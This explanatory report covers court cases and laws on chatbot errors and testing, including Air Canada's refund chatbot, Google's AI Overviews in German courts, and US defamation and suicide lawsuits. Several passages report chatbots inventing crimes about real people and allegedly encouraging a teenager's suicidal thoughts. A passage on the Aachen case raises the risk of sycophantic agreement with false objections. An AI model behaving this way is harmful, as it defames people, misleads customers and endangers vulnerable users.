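Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that said passengers could not apply after travelling.

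Moffatt booked flights in both directions and applied for the reduction within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, treated the dispute as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things:

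1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. What it told Moffatt was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It was negligent in doing so.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the information.
5. Relying on it caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but did not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

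Rivers calculated that the two flights should have cost $979.48 in Canadian dollars, including taxes and charges. He put the amount Moffatt had paid at $1,630.36 and awarded the difference, $650.88, plus interest and fees. (The ticket prices listed in the decision add up to $1,640.36, so the award appears to be $10 too low.)

The tribunal did not establish whether Air Canada's chatbot used generative AI, although people often cite the case as a ruling on AI hallucination. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT's public release. It may have been repeating an outdated script. The tribunal's reasoning would apply either way, but its decisions do not bind other courts.

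Rivers also did not explain how much testing would have counted as reasonable care. A simple comparison of the chatbot's answers about fares with the airline's web pages would have found this fault. If the shop keeps a dated record of such checks, it will at least have evidence of care to show a court.

### AI Overviews in the German courts

The Canadian case concerned a company's statements about its own rules. A German case was about whether Google is responsible for statements in its AI Overviews about other businesses.

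In January 2026, people who searched for Verlagshaus24, a publisher's online shop, with the German word for "scam" saw an overview that began "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The overview linked the publisher to unrelated companies and accused it of luring customers into subscription traps. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

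The publisher's lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. Eight days later, Google was still showing a similar overview. On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Google argued that it had merely displayed other people's information, as a search engine does. Under earlier German rulings, a search engine is liable for material on other websites only after someone points out an obvious violation. Google also argued that the links showed where the information came from, and that informed users know not to trust AI blindly.

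The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and contained claims that were in none of the linked pages. The judges also worried that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the owners of those pages had not made the false claims. They accepted that users could check the links, but held that being able to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

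The judges thought Google could at least compare its overviews with the pages they drew on. This groundedness check would have flagged the supposed link between the publisher and the other companies.

Google also argued that the danger had passed because its system had since learned to give a different answer. The court disagreed because the old claims might return, and Google had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if they did. One corrected answer is also weak evidence that a fault has been fixed.

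The court rejected two of the publisher's complaints, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). One concerned an alleged partnership with a debt collector. The court did not consider this allegation damaging enough to require Google to prove it. The other complaint concerned a claim that neither overview contained.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. Google said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026) points out that Google did not explain how it distinguishes the two.

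German courts have taken different views. On 1 June, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other websites. The law firm Grünecker considers this view closer to how AI search works, and warns that treating every answer as the provider's own could lead to excessive filtering (*AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). The Berlin and Munich rulings do not directly contradict each other, because the Berlin court was deciding whether the summaries were Google's own commercial communication, while the Munich court was dealing with damaging claims that had no source.

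In September, a court in Aachen followed the Munich court. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers to searches, had attributed another former professor's criminal conviction to a doctor who had recently left a university hospital. Google refused to act when the doctor complained. The court banned the claims less than four weeks after he learned of them (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). It remarked that Google would have discovered the error if it had asked its own AI about the doctor's objections. That is a poor way to check a complaint, because a sycophantic model may also accept a false objection. Comparing the answer with court records or other reliable sources would be safer.

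Individuals in Europe can also use data protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. The Munich publisher could not rely on this law because it does not protect companies. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT had given the wrong birthday for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the date. In 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered two of his children. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number of children, so a reader who checked those details could easily have believed the rest.

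### Two American defamation cases

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in one of the first American defamation cases about a chatbot. Fred Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false answer that Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, she found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. She also found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had known the output would probably be false.

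That second finding matters because Walters was a public figure. Under the US Constitution, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This is much harder to prove than carelessness.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is trying to meet that standard in a Delaware suit against Google. The suit lists 22 AI outputs, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Although all 22 date from August to October 2025, Google's spokesperson said when he sued that the claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, its earlier chatbot, that it had "addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025).

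In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss Starbuck's defamation case against Google. The court did not find that Google defamed anyone. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the facts as the plaintiff describes them and ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Starbuck says he sent warnings to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. If the right people at Google read the warnings and did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice.

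Another part of his case is much weaker from a tester's point of view. Starbuck says Google's AI generated an admission of deliberate bias against people like him and of giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Chatbots normally have no access to other users' conversations, and they can generate false statements about themselves as easily as about anyone else. The exact number makes the claim look more reliable than it is. The judge acknowledged that the theory might be "sensational" but would not rule it out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this use of a chatbot's output against its maker.

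Google could also have invoked Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer argue that the law does not cover text that a company's own AI writes. The judge did not have to decide this.

The actual-malice rule could discourage testing, because a company that finds a false accusation in testing and releases its chatbot anyway has created evidence against itself. But where the legal standard is reasonable care, as in Moffatt's case, failing to test itself weakens the company's defense. The incentive to avoid testing also disappears once someone complains, because the company then has notice of the problem. It should add the false claim to its regression test and check several wordings of the question.

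### Is a disclaimer an adequate defence?

Companies have a serious argument for disclaimers, since no current chatbot is free of errors and a useful product might never be released if its maker had to guarantee every answer. A warning lets adults decide how much to rely on the product. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports that the judge in the Walters case noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it could get facts wrong. OpenAI's lawyers, Gibson Dunn, add that the journalist's conversation contained many other signs that the answer was unreliable. A journalist who sees such signs can fairly be expected to check before publishing.

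The argument is weaker when the company is the authority on the subject. Even if the refund assistant displays the notice "AI can make mistakes", a customer has no better source than the shop for the shop's rules. Moffatt's case does not settle whether such a notice would work, because the decision mentions no disclaimer on the chatbot. Air Canada did refer to its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers could not consider them.

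The wording and position of the warning matter too. The Munich court observed that the overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable. In Delaware, Google argued that its warnings meant it could not have acted with malice and nobody could reasonably have believed the outputs. The judge replied that she could not yet tell how the warnings were worded, how prominent they were or who had seen them. OpenAI had won in Georgia only after producing that kind of evidence.

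Even a clear warning, if it is general, applies equally to correct and incorrect answers, so customers can't tell from it which ones to check. It may also make people reject good advice. A chatbot can also contradict its own disclaimer, as New York's did. Nor does a warning help the Aachen doctor, because the people who read it are those searching for him, and some of them may remember the accusation and forget the warning.

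A disclaimer is therefore a reasonable defence for an occasional error that an informed user can easily check, but a poor one for errors the company already knows about or for harm to people outside the conversation. The shop can test its notice by measuring over-reliance and under-reliance with and without it. If customers accept just as many wrong replies with the notice, it does little to prevent harm, though it may help the shop's legal defence.

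Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's main argument was much like this.

### Children and people in crisis

The most serious lawsuits concern users who died. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. She alleged that the product was defective and that its characters had drawn him into a harmful relationship. Character.AI displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up, but a teenager can know this and still depend on a character.

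In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the Constitution. Later that year, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

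The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing of GPT-4o. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. If that count is correct, the case shows why testers should grade whole conversations about self-harm instead of counting helpline referrals, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still give harmful replies in between.

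In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they test for harm to children before and after release, and how they make money from users' attention. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the orders are not evidence of wrongdoing.

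That December, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about what they called "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits, and ways to recall dangerous products and notify users who had received harmful replies. The letter is not legally binding, but companies have reason to take it seriously because attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection rules.

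### What testing does the law require?

For most chatbots, no law sets a required number of test questions or a maximum error rate. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but its strictest rules cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must test these systems before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and declare the systems' accuracy. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 or later.

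The refund assistant would not normally count as high-risk. The Act requires chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, but an assistant that meets this requirement could still give every customer the wrong return period. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also evaluate them for serious risks, but this duty does not extend to a shop that uses one of those models.

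The EU's new product liability rules could matter more to injured users. Member states must write them into national law by 9 December 2026, and they apply to products that companies put on the market after that date. The rules treat software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm or damage to property can claim compensation by showing that the product was defective and caused the harm, without having to prove that the company was careless.

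These rules give companies an indirect reason to test and keep records. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company does not comply. A company cannot use contract terms, including disclaimers, to exclude this liability.

It is less clear how the rules apply to bad advice. Suppose a customer in the EU follows the refund assistant's instruction to keep using a heater that smells of burning, and the heater sets fire to her kitchen. The rules cover this kind of damage, but the directive's introduction states that information is not a product, so the shop might argue that the advice was only information. National courts will have to decide whether such advice counts as a defect in the chatbot or only as wrong information. The rules do not cover purely financial losses, so a customer who only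 loses the price of a kettle would have to rely on other law.

American state laws target particular uses. California and New York require companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to suicidal users and to remind people that they are talking to software. California's law also lets injured users sue, but it excludes bots that only provide customer service. Neither state requires a particular test before release.

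Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots gives suppliers a defence against some claims if they adopt and follow a detailed written policy, which must include testing before release and regularly afterwards. The tests are meant to ensure that the chatbot's replies pose no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed professional. Few companies have trial data that could show this.

Voluntary guidance fills some of the gaps. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile for generative AI that covers 12 kinds of risk, including false statements, which it calls "confabulation", and help with weapons. It advises companies to check sources and citations before release and not to draw broad conclusions from a few informal trials. Most of its recommendations concern how an organisation manages risk as a whole.

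The starter kit from Singapore's IMDA is narrower and more practical for a small team because it explains how to test a finished application and its separate parts. The shop could use the NIST profile to decide who is responsible for the refund assistant and who can withdraw it, and the Singapore kit to plan the tests. Neither document sets a pass mark, so the shop would still have to decide how many wrong answers it could accept.

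Following such guidance can sometimes help a company legally. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers a violation through user feedback or testing, or through an internal review while substantially following the NIST profile. The law mainly forbids intentional abuses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, so it would rarely apply to an unintentional error about refunds. But it gives companies a reason to look for faults, whereas under the actual-malice rule they can be better off not knowing about them.
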